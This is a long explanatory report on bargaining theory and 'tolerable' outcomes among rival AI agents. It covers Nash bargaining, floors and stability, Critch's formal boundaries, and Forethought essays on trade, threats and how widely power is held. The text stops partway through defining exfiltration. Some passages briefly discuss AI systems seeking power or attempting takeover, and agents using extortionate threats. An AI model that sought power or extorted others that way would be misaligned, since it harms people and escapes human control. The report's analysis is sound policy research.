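# Aiming for tolerable rather than optimal outcomes among rival AI agents

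## Rival agents, bargaining and what makes an outcome tolerable

Many people who study the future of artificial intelligence expect a world in which several powerful AI agents act on behalf of different companies, governments and individuals, with goals that sometimes conflict. One way to prepare is to work out which outcome would be best overall and steer towards it. A smaller group of writers looks instead for an outcome that every party can tolerate, even if another outcome would score higher on a measure of total good.

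The proposals rely mostly on two ideas. The first is that agents should respect one another's boundaries, roughly as people respect bodies, homes and national borders. The second is that if advanced technology makes the world vastly richer, everyone may prefer a decent share of the gains to a fight over the whole. The worry about both is that some agents may become far stronger than others and have no obvious reason to keep to an arrangement they could break. Examining that worry requires a few terms from economics, mostly from bargaining theory, the study of how parties with different interests reach agreements.

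### Goals as numbers

In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions to pursue goals, such as a person, a firm, a state or an AI system. Economists describe an agent's goals with a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers.

The numbers need not stand for money or pleasure. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains how the mathematician John von Neumann derived them from choices. Take two outcomes, one worse and one better, and label them 0 and 1. To place a third outcome that lies between them, look for a lottery over the original two that the agent finds exactly as good. If the agent would just as soon have the third outcome as a lottery with a one-in-five chance of the better prize and a four-in-five chance of the worse, then the third outcome has utility 1/5. Von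 Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that the method works for any agent whose preferences meet a handful of consistency conditions. (One of them: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.)

The labels 0 and 1 were arbitrary, though. Schwarz compares utility to temperature. Ten and twenty degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so it makes no sense to call the warmer day "twice as hot". Only the relative sizes of the steps between values are meaningful. In an ice-cream example from LessWrong's entry *utility function*, the step from vanilla to chocolate is 60% as large as the step from no ice cream to vanilla. Doubling every number or adding five to each doesn't change the agent's behavior.

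This freedom is harmless for a single agent but causes trouble with two, because nothing ties one agent's zero or unit to the other's. An outcome with utility 60 for one agent and 35 for another does not necessarily leave the first better off. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008), an encyclopedia entry, the economist John Harsanyi distinguishes two comparisons that people tend to confuse. Maximising the sum of utilities requires comparing differences, to judge whether one party gains more from a change than another loses. Helping the worst-off requires comparing levels, to identify who they are.

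Many economists and philosophers hold that such comparisons of welfare are meaningless because nobody has direct access to another mind. Harsanyi thought this was an exaggeration. He argued that people's tastes differ because of their genes, education and experience, so we can estimate how a person with given traits would fare in a given position, and these estimates are meaningful even if they are often wrong. But he expected the errors to grow with the cultural and social distance between the people involved. An AI system with no body and no childhood is presumably more distant from us than any human stranger, which is a reason to prefer rules that don't require such comparisons.

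### Agreements and fallbacks

A Pareto improvement, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off, each by its own standards. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes from which no Pareto improvement is possible, so one party can gain only if another loses. Neither concept requires comparing one party's utility with another's, but the frontier usually contains many outcomes, some of them very lopsided.

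Bargaining theory aims to predict or prescribe where on the frontier the parties end up. In the standard model, as Kıbrıs (2008) describes it in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, a bargaining problem consists of the set of payoffs the parties could reach by agreeing and the disagreement point, which is the payoff each party gets if bargaining fails. In his example, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate the tariff the country will charge on European goods. If the talks fail, the country keeps its old tariff and stays outside the Union. An agreement needs the consent of both sides, but either side can bring about the disagreement point by refusing, so no party has reason to accept less than its disagreement payoff.

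The best-known rule for choosing an agreement is John Nash's, from 1950. It selects the agreement that maximizes the product of the parties' gains, where each party's gain is its payoff minus its disagreement payoff. Nash showed that no other rule meets four conditions together. The agreement must lie on the Pareto frontier. If swapping the parties would leave the bargaining problem unchanged, they must get equal payoffs. Changing the unit or zero of anyone's utility must not change which agreement is chosen. And if the parties would choose some agreement from a large set, they must still choose it after other options are removed.

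That last condition has always had critics. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived a different unique solution from a different set of four conditions. Their rule gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. Some will also find it unfair that more risk-averse parties do worse under Nash's rule. When Kıbrıs makes the candidate country more risk-averse, the tariff it obtains falls from 1/2 to 1/3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The theory offers several defensible best points, and the choice among them depends on which conditions one finds compelling.

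Theorists also disagree on whether a bargaining rule is a forecast or advice. Nash meant his as a forecast. In a RAND Corporation paper, *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950), he set out to derive a solution from a model of the negotiation as well as from general conditions. Others read the same rule as guidance for an arbitrator. Both purposes come up with AI agents, and it helps to have a separate test for each.

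### Tolerable and stable

Call the least that a party needs for an outcome to be acceptable its floor. Write *u_i(x)* for the utility of outcome *x* to party *i*, and *t_i* for that party's floor. An outcome is tolerable if

*u_i(x)* ≥ *t_i* for every party *i*.

The definition involves comparing each party's utility only with that party's own floor, without maximising anything. If a party's utility is measured in new units, its floor is converted too, so the same outcomes still count as tolerable.

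The difficulty is choosing the floor, and there are at least three candidates. A party might refuse any arrangement that leaves it worse off than it is today. It might insist only on survival or its basic needs. Or it might refuse anything below its fighting value, which is what it can expect to get from open conflict minus what it would lose by fighting.

These come apart quickly. Suppose that agents A and B each hold 50 units of some resource and care only about how much they have. A needs 10 units to survive and B needs 20. A is much the stronger, and could expect the equivalent of 70 units from a war, against 10 for B. Here is how three ways of dividing the 100 units fare:

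| Division (A, B) | Present position (50, 50) | Basic needs (10, 20) | Fighting value (70, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 50 | Both satisfied | Both satisfied | A falls short |
| 75, 25 | B falls short | Both satisfied | Both satisfied |
| 85, 15 | B falls short | B falls short | Both satisfied |

With a fixed total, the present-position floor permits only the existing division, which A has a motive to overturn. The basic-needs floor permits more divisions, and any that gives A between 70 and 80 units keeps B alive and gives A no reason to fight. But such a division doesn't always exist. If B needed 35 units instead of 20, no division would both meet B's needs and match what A could get by force.

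For this reason, this report uses a separate word, "stable", for the third candidate, fighting value. A settlement is a division of resources and rights that the parties keep to without fighting. It is stable if it gives every party at least its fighting value, now and at each later date. Tolerability is a standard for judging outcomes, while stability is closer to a forecast of whether an outcome will last. Where "tolerable" appears without qualification, the floor is survival, basic needs or present position.

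Fighting value also differs from the disagreement point, because two parties who fail to agree may carry on as before rather than fight. The two are the same only when a breakdown in talks means war.

### Three rules and one example

Now let A and B choose among three options. Each has a floor of 30, and the disagreement point is (0, 0).

| Option (A, B) | Sum | Nash product | Lower of the two payoffs | Floors of 30 met? |
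|---|---|---|---|---|
| (100, 5) | 105 | 500 | 5 | No |
| (60, 35) | 95 | 2,100 | 35 | Yes |
| (45, 45) | 90 | 2,025 | 45 | Yes |

All three options beat the fallback for both agents, and none is a Pareto improvement on another. Maximising the sum selects (100, 5), which leaves B far below its floor. Maximising Nash's product selects (60, 35). Maximin, the rule that makes the worst-off party as well off as possible, selects (45, 45). The tolerability test rules out only (100, 5). A prefers (60, 35) and B prefers (45, 45), so they need a second rule to choose between them. Even a wasteful outcome such as (30, 30) would pass the test, although both of these options would be better for both agents.

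In return, the filter's results don't depend on the units each agent uses. Suppose B reports its utilities in units one tenth the size, so that every number for B grows tenfold and its floor becomes 300, while the outcomes themselves stay the same. Maximising the sum now selects the option that was (45, 45), with a total of 495, and maximin switches to the one that was (60, 35). Nash's rule still selects the same option, and the same options remain tolerable. If nobody can settle how A's units relate to B's, the sum and maximin give no reliable guidance here.

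Nash's rule also has a weakness, because its result depends on each party's fallback. If B's disagreement payoff is 20 instead of 0, the products become 900 for (60, 35) and 1,125 for (45, 45), so the choice changes to (45, 45). Each party therefore has a motive to improve its own fallback, or to damage the other side's, before the talks begin.

Bargaining theorists usually let the parties agree on lotteries too, and floors then have to be defined more carefully. With lotteries allowed, Nash's rule selects a mixture of the two tolerable options, with expected payoffs of (56.25, 37.5). The rule of Kalai and Smorodinsky selects roughly (66.7, 30), which gives each agent two thirds of the most it could get and puts B exactly on its floor. But that point is an average of a one-in-six chance of (100, 5) and a five-in-six chance of (60, 35), so B has a one-in-six chance of ending up with 5. If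 B needs to reach its floor to survive, an average of 30 is not enough, and the floor has to apply to the actual outcome.

The stability test sorts the same options differently. If a fight would leave both agents with nothing, all three options are stable, even the intolerable (100, 5), because B would do worse by fighting. If A could expect 50 from a fight and B nothing, (45, 45) becomes unstable, and only (60, 35) passes both tests.

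### Neighbouring ideas

"Good enough" will remind some readers of satisficing, an idea that goes back to the economist Herbert Simon. His *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) describes a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. The seller classes each offer as satisfactory or unsatisfactory and takes a satisfactory one. A rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but offers may arrive one at a time, and Simon doubted that people could do the calculations full optimisation requires.

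Simon's seller is one agent with one threshold, who settles for a good enough outcome because finding the best is too hard. Among rival agents, each party has its own floor, and the reason for using floors is that the parties disagree about what is best. Agents with unlimited computing power would still disagree if each set out to maximise its own utility. Simon did touch on the many-party case when he suggested replacing the single pay-off number, for a group decision, with a list of numbers, one for each member.

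Maximin is a closer relative, since it also looks after the party at the bottom. In political philosophy it is the principle of John Rawls, who judged a society's economic arrangements chiefly by how the worst-off group fares. But it is still a maximising rule. It would take (45, 45) over (60, 35) however much A lost by the change, and it needs the comparison of levels that Harsanyi described. (Simon's paper contains a "max-min rule" as well, but that one concerns a single agent guarding against the worst that might happen to it.)

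Tolerance in the moral sense is different from the tolerability of an outcome. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration* entry, the philosopher Rainer Forst says that to tolerate a practice is to think it wrong and still have reasons, on balance, for letting it be. Cohen (2013), in *Toleration*, adds that the reasons must be principled, so someone who holds back out of laziness or fear isn't tolerating anything. An outcome can be tolerable whatever the agents' motives are. Two agents that keep the peace only because war would use up too many resources can satisfy every definition given above.

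The arrangement between rival agents resembles what Forst calls the coexistence conception of toleration, in which groups of roughly equal power put up with each other because the alternatives are worse. His example is the Peace of Augsburg of 1555, between the Catholic and Lutheran powers of the Holy Roman Empire. He also notes that once the balance of power changes, the stronger group may no longer see a reason to hold back.

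### Where the AI proposals came from

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, brought the abundance argument to an audience concerned with AI in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), a talk at an effective altruism conference in London. He asked his listeners to plan for "Pareto-preferred" futures, which more or less everyone would strongly prefer. His standard is looser than the textbook one in allowing a few exceptions, but stricter in requiring large gains all round. He called the region of outcomes in which all parties see such gains "Paretotopia", and argued that AI-driven growth could bring it within reach.

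The AI researcher Andrew Critch brought boundaries into the discussion in 2022, when he began his *«Boundaries» Sequence* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. He planned to start with a gap in the foundations of game theory, move on to problems in effective altruism and AI alignment, and end with the risk of human extinction. The opening post (audio reading, LessWrong Curated Podcast, 2022) presents boundaries as a concept missing from bargaining theory that could help determine the disagreement point.

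*Gaming the Future*, by Allison Duettmann, Christine Peterson and Mark S. Miller, argues that a civilisation based on voluntary exchange should, as a rule of thumb, move in directions that help some without harming others, because people tend to consent only to what they expect to benefit them. In the revised version, Duettmann (2024) extends this argument to software agents whose wants may be very alien to human ones. In her acknowledgements, she credits the original ideas behind Paretotopia to Miller, working with Drexler.

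Also in 2024, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published the essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. He asks how humans should treat AI systems with different values, and how far liberal habits such as tolerance and respect for boundaries can extend to them.

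## Why aim for tolerable outcomes rather than the best one

Settling for a tolerable outcome when a better one is possible needs some justification. The writers who recommend it seldom lay out their reasoning step by step, but most of it fits into four premises and a conclusion:

1. Agents disagree about which outcome is best, and the disagreement will last.
2. No procedure for settling the disagreement is acceptable to all of them.
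3. An attempt to impose one answer provokes resistance.
4. The worst outcomes are much worse than a middling one.
5. So a framework that rules out the worst outcomes is a better target than the best outcome.

The argument has a gap because premise 4 compares middling outcomes only with the worst ones, not with the best. If the best outcome were a thousand times better than a middling one, even a risky attempt at it might be worthwhile. The main objection to the approach starts from this gap, but the earlier premises also need checking.

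### Will the disagreement last?

Many proposals for aligning AI with human values assume that rational agents with enough time and information would end up agreeing. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, call this assumption the "Axiom of Rational Convergence" and try to do without it. They compare this to replacing Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which gives a different but equally consistent geometry. People disagree about whether a fair division follows equal shares, need, effort or rank, and many such disputes seem to persist no matter how much education and discussion people have. Leibo and colleagues add that people can't easily tell which of their own norms are essential to cooperation and which are local custom, because breaking either kind is punished in the same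 way.

*Societal and technological progress* mainly argues against "coherent extrapolated volition", a 2004 proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, one reader objected that the proposal would not force anyone to agree, since the AI would act only where human values already cohere. A co-author replied that someone has to work out where they cohere, and will do so from inside one culture, so the result would look like an imposition to people in another. This is a good reply to any particular attempt to build such a system, but it doesn't refute the abstract idea, as the co-author more or less conceded.

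*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, offers better support for premise 1, although they reject the conclusion. It points out that health, wealth and autonomy are useful for almost any goal, so today's agreement about them tells us little about what people ultimately value. In the same way, two people who start from the same spot and walk ten metres will still be close together whichever directions they take, but after a hundred miles they could be far apart.

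Forethought doubts that superintelligent advisers would lead people to agree on what is best, though they would presumably clear up the factual errors that may lie behind some disputes, such as those over euthanasia. If there are objective moral truths, they may be so alien that people who learn them feel no urge to act on them. If there are none, people have too many open choices to make for agreement to be likely. Even two utilitarians who care only about pleasant experience would have to agree on which experiences are best and what kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently.

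AI systems would probably widen the range of goals. *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of Foresight Institute's *Gaming the Future*, argues that means tend to turn into ends. Evolution favoured parental care because it spreads genes, but parents love their children for their own sake. An economy full of specialised AI systems would have many more intermediate goals that could turn into ends in the same way. Premise 1 seems the safest of the four.

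### Procedures and resistance

Premise 2 is less secure. People do disagree about how to settle disagreements. As Leibo and colleagues note, some communities trust repeated experiments and others trust sacred texts or the wisdom of elders. Formal voting and bargaining rules are of limited help, because the choice of rule affects the answer. Under majority rule, Forethought observes, a majority could ban something it cares little about even if a minority values it highly. The outcome of Nash's bargaining rule can depend on when the parties use it, since people who are easy to satisfy now may want ever more once they are very rich.

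But a framework for living together is also a procedure. If no procedure is acceptable to everyone, no constitution is either, and the premise undermines the conclusion it is supposed to support. *Iterate the Game*, the final chapter of the Foresight Institute's *Gaming the Future*, raises a version of this worry. The book warns against locking in one future but also recommends specific legal and technical arrangements, which might repeat that mistake. The chapter's answer is that later generations will inherit some set of rules even if we do nothing.

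A more useful answer, from Leibo and colleagues, is that people go along with rules for many reasons. They may accept a judge's ruling because they respect the court, fear the police, profit from the system or are just used to it. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the US government enforced school desegregation on people who bitterly opposed it. So a framework can survive without everyone's approval. But this means some parties live under rules they reject, so defenders of tolerable outcomes can't claim that only their opponents impose anything. Premise 2 is plausible as a claim about ranking outcomes, but much less so as a claim about rules for coexistence.

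*Welcome New Players* argues that people with a stake in the existing order will oppose whatever threatens their interests, in the extreme case by attacking a rival before it can take over. Leibo and colleagues expect milder resistance to AI systems that apply one moral standard everywhere, and they fear that such systems would erode trust and destabilise institutions.

Still, imposition sometimes works. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Many countries abolished slavery because Britain pressed them to. Germany and Japan embraced democratic values after losing the Second World War. Forethought lists these cases to show how outside pressure can change moral beliefs, but they also count against premise 3. In each case the imposing side was far stronger, at least by the end, and few people today regret the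 results, though the German and Japanese cases required a world war. The premise is most convincing when the parties are similarly strong.

Leaving power dispersed also has dangers, and *Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists them alongside the dangers of concentrating it. If one organisation controls the most advanced AI, it may lock in bad values, reward the most ruthless people inside it and become a single point of failure. If many organisations control it, dangerous biological and cyber capabilities may spread, any of the actors may attempt a takeover, and all of them can get stuck in situations that none wants. The essay concludes only that the dispersed option deserves more attention than it gets, and a list of risks on each side probably can't support a much stronger conclusion.

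### A constitution that maximises nothing

*Gaming the Future* gives the fullest version of the positive case. It describes civilisation as an existing superintelligence that combines the knowledge of millions of people and institutions through voluntary exchange, without needing them to agree on a goal. A note to *Welcome New Players* says that civilisation has a direction but "does not have a utility function", and that its safety depends on not having one. The book therefore favours admitting AI systems into this framework a few at a time over building one system with the right values and putting it in charge.

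The book's model is the US Constitution. James Madison thought that government was necessary because people aren't angels, and that it needed controls because the people running it aren't angels either. The framers gave each official only the power needed for the job and set institutions against each other, which made government somewhat slower and less efficient. In the book's account, they were trying to prevent tyranny rather than create an ideal society. The book recommends the same attitude to advanced AI. It argues that the possible disasters are so many and so bad that we would do "extraordinarily well simply avoiding the worst cases".

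*Iterate the Game* requires the arrangement to preserve a balance among many players until later, more capable ones can improve it. It also requires those later players to expect more from using the arrangement than from gambling on overthrowing it, which is the stability test from the previous section applied to future generations.

The analogy establishes that designers can guard against the worst outcomes without first agreeing on the best one, but it is weaker evidence that the method works. The book notes that most US citizens now live better than they would have if the founders hadn't tried, but nobody can test that comparison. The Constitution also protected slavery for more than seventy years and did not prevent a civil war. The people who negotiated it found it tolerable, but enslaved people had no part in the negotiations.

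A framework based on consent does little for anyone who has no way of refusing. Forethought points out that people slaughter some 200 million chickens a day, and that chickens can't organise or strike. The problem is likely to come back. Engineers may one day create digital minds that never complain about their treatment, even if the treatment is wrong. *Gaming the Future* attributes the difficulty with animals to the lack of any voluntary arrangement between species, but its main hope is that humans will secure such an arrangement for themselves before AI systems become the stronger party.

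### Sewing a quilt

Leibo and colleagues reach similar conclusions through a different argument. They take their central image from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a huge patchwork quilt rather than to getting a clearer view of some deep truth. They also borrow the blogger Scott Alexander's distinction between "mistake theorists", who think that people disagree because somebody has made an error, and "conflict theorists", who think that people often want incompatible things and that more thinking won't change this.

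For a conflict theorist, the sensible question is how to live together. A working legislature is a good example, because members of opposing parties can pass laws without sharing values as long as they follow the rules of the chamber. Applied to AI, the approach leads to four design principles:

- AI systems should know a lot about the setting they are used in. A joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant may be out of place in technical support.
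- Communities should be able to shape the norms of the systems they use, within limits set by the wider society.
- Systems should go on adjusting to approval and disapproval after their release.
- Authority over all this should lie with many overlapping bodies, from individual users to regulators.

Leibo and colleagues treat an AI system that seeks power as one case of a general problem, the concentration of power in any person, group or machine. They would put less effort into perfecting each system's motives and more into building institutions that stop any one party from dominating the others. They answer the charge of relativism by arguing that a society needs sound institutions whatever values its members hold, so we can study which institutions keep the peace without deciding whose values are right.

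LessWrong readers had doubts. One said that some practices are simply atrocities, and would rather fight communities that cherish them than compromise. The paper partly answers this by allowing pluralist societies to condemn extremes such as war crimes. But that sets a limit on what they tolerate, and somebody has to decide where it lies.

Another reader expected autonomous AI far beyond human ability before 2028 and thought that a theory of polite chatbots missed the point. The author replied that impoliteness is only the most visible current example of inappropriate behaviour, and that the possible harm from such behaviour grows as people give AI systems more authority. A third reader suspected that getting an AI to follow human norms when nobody can punish it may not differ much from giving it a bare minimum of human values. I think this objection is the hardest of the three to answer,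 because the theory has AI systems learn norms from sanctions. The paper calls for decentralised feedback that becomes stronger when someone tries to manipulate it, but doesn't explain how to build it.

### What a tolerable future might give up

*Convergence and Compromise* is part of *Better Futures*, a Forethought essay series that starts from the idea that only a narrow range of likely futures would achieve most of the possible value. A future could be free of war, disease and poverty, delight almost everyone alive today, and still fall far short of how good it could have been.

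Views that agree on modest improvements could diverge as people become better at producing exactly what they want. One view holds that a good life consists of pleasant experiences, and another that it consists of getting what you want. Both recommend curing diseases. With much more advanced technology, followers of the first might aim for undifferentiated bliss with hardly any desires, in which followers of the second would find little to value. The *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* has an example closer to current debates. Some people think a great future has to remain recognisably human, while others hope for successors with quite different values. Both groups want to avoid an AI catastrophe, but they may disagree profoundly about what should come next.

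Rules that guarantee everyone a minimum cover the part on which such views agree, but they may get in the way of the rest. *Exploring cooperation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that insisting on strict Pareto improvements excludes many changes that would be better overall. Separately, it points out that reaching a better arrangement may require going through worse ones. A group playing hearts that would rather play poker can switch games all at once, but there may be no single rule change that improves the game. A society that bans whatever most people find intolerable might also ban the very best things. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* suggests that, from the point of view of someone who values only pleasure, many rich countries have already done this by outlawing psychedelic drugs.

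### When trade recovers the loss

Groups with different values can trade, and sometimes trade gives each almost everything it wants. Suppose two groups, A and B, each control 50 of the 100 available units of resources. The table shows each group's result as a percentage of what it would get if it controlled all 100 units.

| What the groups want | Best arrangement | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A needs only 1 unit, B wants as much as possible | A keeps 1 unit, B gets 99 | 100% | 99% |
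| Both want as much as possible, and one way of using resources is 90% ideal for each | All 100 units go to the shared use | 90% | 90% |
| Both want as much as possible, and neither values the other's use | Each keeps its 50 units | 50% | 50% |

In Forethought's example of the first kind, people with ordinary tastes turn the Milky Way into a pleasant utopia and leave all the other galaxies to a minority of utilitarians. Its example of the second is a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise, which would suit people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom. The last row is the discouraging one, because with ten such groups of equal size, each would end up with 10%.

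Similar values don't necessarily make trade easier. If Annie and Bob both care about worship but believe in different gods, they have less to offer each other than either has to offer Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment.

A lot depends on how value grows with resources. Forethought calls a view linear if twice the resources are worth twice as much, and bounded if value approaches a ceiling as resources grow. Bounded views take few resources to satisfy. If nobody carries out threats, Forethought expects trade to produce a mostly great future by the standards of most bounded views, and to fall short mainly by the standards of linear ones.

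### When threats destroy it

If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether or not Bob complies, he is probably worse off than if Alice had never existed.

Carrying out even a few threats can do serious damage. Suppose the parties spend 5 of their 100 units on carrying out threats, and in Bob's view a unit spent on harm is twenty times as bad as a unit spent well is good. Even if the other 95 units all went to things he values, the total would be 95 − 100, or −5, which is worse than an empty universe. The problem is worse on some bounded views, because good and bad things count separately and more of the good can't make up for the bad. Forethought concludes that if carried-out threats use a small but meaningful share of resources, a mostly great future is likely only on a bounded view that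 adds good and bad together and gives the bad no great extra weight.

This part of the objection supports the other side, because a framework for ruling out the worst outcomes would naturally include a rule against extortion. Forethought recommends trying hard to prevent such threats, even if that means giving up something else of value. But Moorhouse and MacAskill don't think it's obvious that the parties would agree on a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that the system would last. They also say they haven't studied threats in much depth, though the subject is important. Other researchers have published little on it, since merely learning about threats can sometimes make them more likely.

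MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. He raised his estimate to between 5% and 10% because of these arguments about trade and convergence.

### How many people should hold power?

If trade is the most promising route to a very good future, it matters who is around to trade. Forethought's 2026 essay *The value of moral diversity* estimates that roughly 10,000 to one million people should share power after AI has transformed the economy, provided they differ from each other about as much as randomly chosen people do today.

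The main model has three kinds of powerholder. "Bodhisattvas" want to use distant galaxies in the way that is actually best, "rivals" want the same galaxies for something incompatible, and "easygoers" are content with the Milky Way and its neighbours. If *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals divide the distant galaxies equally, the share of possible value achieved is *B*/(*R* + *B*). If there are no bodhisattvas or rivals, the share is zero.

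Suppose that one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. Among 100 powerholders, the chance of finding at least one person of either kind is only about 2%, so the expected share is about 1%. The expected share rises to about 9% with 1,000 powerholders and 43% with 10,000, then levels off near 50%. Adding more powerholders after that makes the result more predictable but doesn't improve it on average.

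Another model concerns goods that everyone values a little. Each person gets 1 unit of value from each unit of resources spent on a private project and *m* units of value from each unit spent on a shared one. If *N* people each move one unit of resources to the shared project, each loses 1 unit of value and gains *m* × *N*, so the deal is worthwhile once *N* is at least 1/*m*. A project that people value a thousandth as much as their own needs a thousand participants. The essay also predicts that powerholders will think more carefully about their values if some of their equals disagree with them, since a lone dictator would mostly hear from flatterers.

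However, a larger group is more likely to include a "destroyer", someone willing and able to ruin the future for everyone. *Gaming the Future* also allows for such people, and *Meet the Players* says that some players' values "include the destruction of the playing field". Forethought's essay guesses that between one person in 10,000 and one in 100 million would be a destroyer. When the main model includes destroyers, adding powerholders beyond about 10,000 becomes harmful, although the essay considers it fairly unlikely that one person could do so much damage alone.

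These figures depend on guesses that span several orders of magnitude. The estimate for bodhisattvas alone runs from one person in four to one in a million. The essay also assumes that the correct morality is linear, and it leaves out fairness and the tendency of people who seize power together to resemble each other. Its author suspects that the true optimum is higher than in the models. The exact numbers have less effect on the practical conclusion that preventing a coup by a handful of people matters more than preventing a moderate concentration of wealth. Someone who cares only about reaching the best future therefore has a reason to keep power spread out, which defenders of tolerable outcomes also want.

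### What the choice depends on

The remaining dispute is partly about quantities. Suppose one agent values the best outcome at 100 and a disaster at 0. An attempt at the best outcome succeeds with probability *p* and otherwise ends in disaster. A framework for tolerable outcomes holds with probability *q*, giving an outcome the agent values at *T*, and otherwise also ends in disaster. The framework is the better choice when *q* × *T* is greater than 100 × *p*.

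Suppose the best outcome is worth 100, a tolerable one 50 and disaster 0. If the framework has an 80% chance of holding, trying for the best outcome is better only if it has more than a 40% chance of success. For someone with a linear view, who might value the tolerable outcome at only 5, a chance above 4% is enough. But if disaster is as bad as the best outcome is good, at −100, the same person should prefer the framework unless the attempt has more than a 42% chance. Premise 4 can therefore greatly strengthen the case for the framework, but only if trying for the best outcome carries a greater risk of disaster than the framework does.

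If ten equally strong groups with incompatible goals each try to impose the outcome they consider best, each has at most a 10% chance of succeeding by its own standards, even if the competition is peaceful. A much stronger group can expect better odds. The winner might also be wrong about what is best, and its victory would then lock in the mistake.

The two aims needn't be exclusive, although the calculation treats them that way. A framework that keeps the peace, prevents extortion and permits trade leaves room for people to pursue much better futures later, and this possibility should count towards *T*. How much it adds depends on whether people's values turn out to be compatible and whether the framework lasts that long.

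## What a boundary is and what counts as violating it

Agents with very different goals can follow a rule only if they all understand it. A rule against violating boundaries looks promising because people already follow versions of it, such as knocking before entering a house or asking before hugging a colleague. Andrew Critch has tried to define boundaries precisely enough for one rule to apply to a bacterium, a person and a country. His mathematics handles direct interference fairly well, but consent, deception and neglect are harder to capture.

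### A fallback that bargaining can't destroy

Critch started from a problem in game theory. When agents meet repeatedly or can make commitments, a huge range of outcomes can be an equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by changing its behaviour alone. Bargaining rules such as Nash's narrow the range to a single point, but they treat each party's disagreement payoff, which is what it gets if the talks fail, as a constant. Critch (2022) points out in *«Boundaries», Part 1* that this payoff can depend on what happens during the talks. For example, if someone threatens you in a business negotiation, you might have them arrested instead of going home. Nash himself wrote about this limitation in 1953, three years after he proposed his rule.

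Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, care only about how much they get, and would have 40 units each if they walked away. Nash's rule gives each party its fallback plus half of what is left over, so both get 50. Now suppose A can credibly threaten to raid B's home and cut B's fallback to 10, while B can't do the same to A. The rule then gives A 65 units and B 35, so A gains 15 units without carrying out the threat.

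A constant fallback therefore requires a safe place to retreat to. Critch observes that for many people this place is their home. Norms such as "mind your own business" and "don't threaten to attack people" also simplify negotiations outside the home, because everyone has a well-defined alternative, which is to go back and do their own thing.

Critch would identify each party's fallback by looking at what protects that party before the talks begin. A physical barrier may be strong enough to let an agent withdraw and use whatever it has inside. If there isn't one, a social convention may protect the agent instead. If there is neither, he asks whether the agents would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries before they knew which position they would occupy. That hypothetical agreement is presumably the weakest protection, since an agent that knows its position can ignore it.

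In the comments on Critch's post, Vladimir Nesov suggested that there may be a series of fallbacks. When a bargain fails, the parties move one step closer to open conflict, with tighter and less comfortable boundaries, and may try to bargain again from there. War between states fits this pattern well. Critch describes it as almost entirely about crossing existing boundaries and deciding where new ones will be. If Nesov is right, boundaries limit how far each failure sets the parties back, but they don't supply the single fixed point that the theory requires.

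### Dividing the world in four

Critch's examples of boundaries are a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a firewall around a computer network, the separation of two social groups and a national border. Each physically or cognitively separates a living system from its environment, and its location doesn't depend only on that system's opinion. The term "living system" is broad enough to include a country whose government is too divided to behave like an agent.

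This idea would not be new to biologists. The commenter Jan Kulveit pointed to the neuroscientist Karl Friston and to the study of autopoiesis, which is how living things produce and maintain themselves. Critch replied that these ideas had not adequately reached economics and game theory, the fields he was writing about.

The formal definition is in a later post, Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022). It describes the world as a sequence of complete states, one for each time step, where the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one. Each state has four components:

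- The environment, *E*, is everything outside the system.
- The passive boundary, *P*, consists of the features of the boundary that the environment mainly controls, such as the light falling on a person's retinas. Critch also calls these perceptions.
- The active boundary, *A*, consists of the features that the inside mainly controls, such as the movements of the person's lips. These are the system's actions.
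- The interior, *V*, is everything inside. Critch's word for it is "viscera", but it includes thoughts as well as organs.

Everything in the world belongs to exactly one of the four components. It helps to picture them as separate regions of space, although they needn't be.

The boundary works if all influence between the interior and the environment passes through it. The environment affects the perceptions, which affect the interior, and the interior affects the actions, which affect the environment. A direct effect of the environment on someone's thoughts, or of those thoughts on the environment, would be a leak.

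Statisticians call a set of variables that separates two others in this way a Markov blanket. Once you know the state of the blanket, learning about one side tells you nothing more about the other. Critch calls his version "approximate", because real boundaries leak a little, and "directed", because it has separate channels for inward and outward influence.

### Measuring the leaks

Critch measures a leak using mutual information, the amount by which learning one thing reduces your uncertainty about another. It is counted in bits, and learning the result of a fair coin toss gives you one bit.

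Infiltration at time *t* is the mutual information, written *I*, between the inside at the next step and the environment now, given everything about the inside and the boundary now:

Infiltration = *I*( *V*ₜ₊₁, *A*ₜ₊₁ ; *E*ₜ | *V*ₜ, *A*ₜ, *P*ₜ )

Infiltration is how much knowing about the environment would help an observer predict a person's next thoughts and actions, if the observer already knew the person's current thoughts, actions and perceptions. If the boundary is perfect, knowing about the environment wouldn't help at all.

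Exfiltration is the mirror image:

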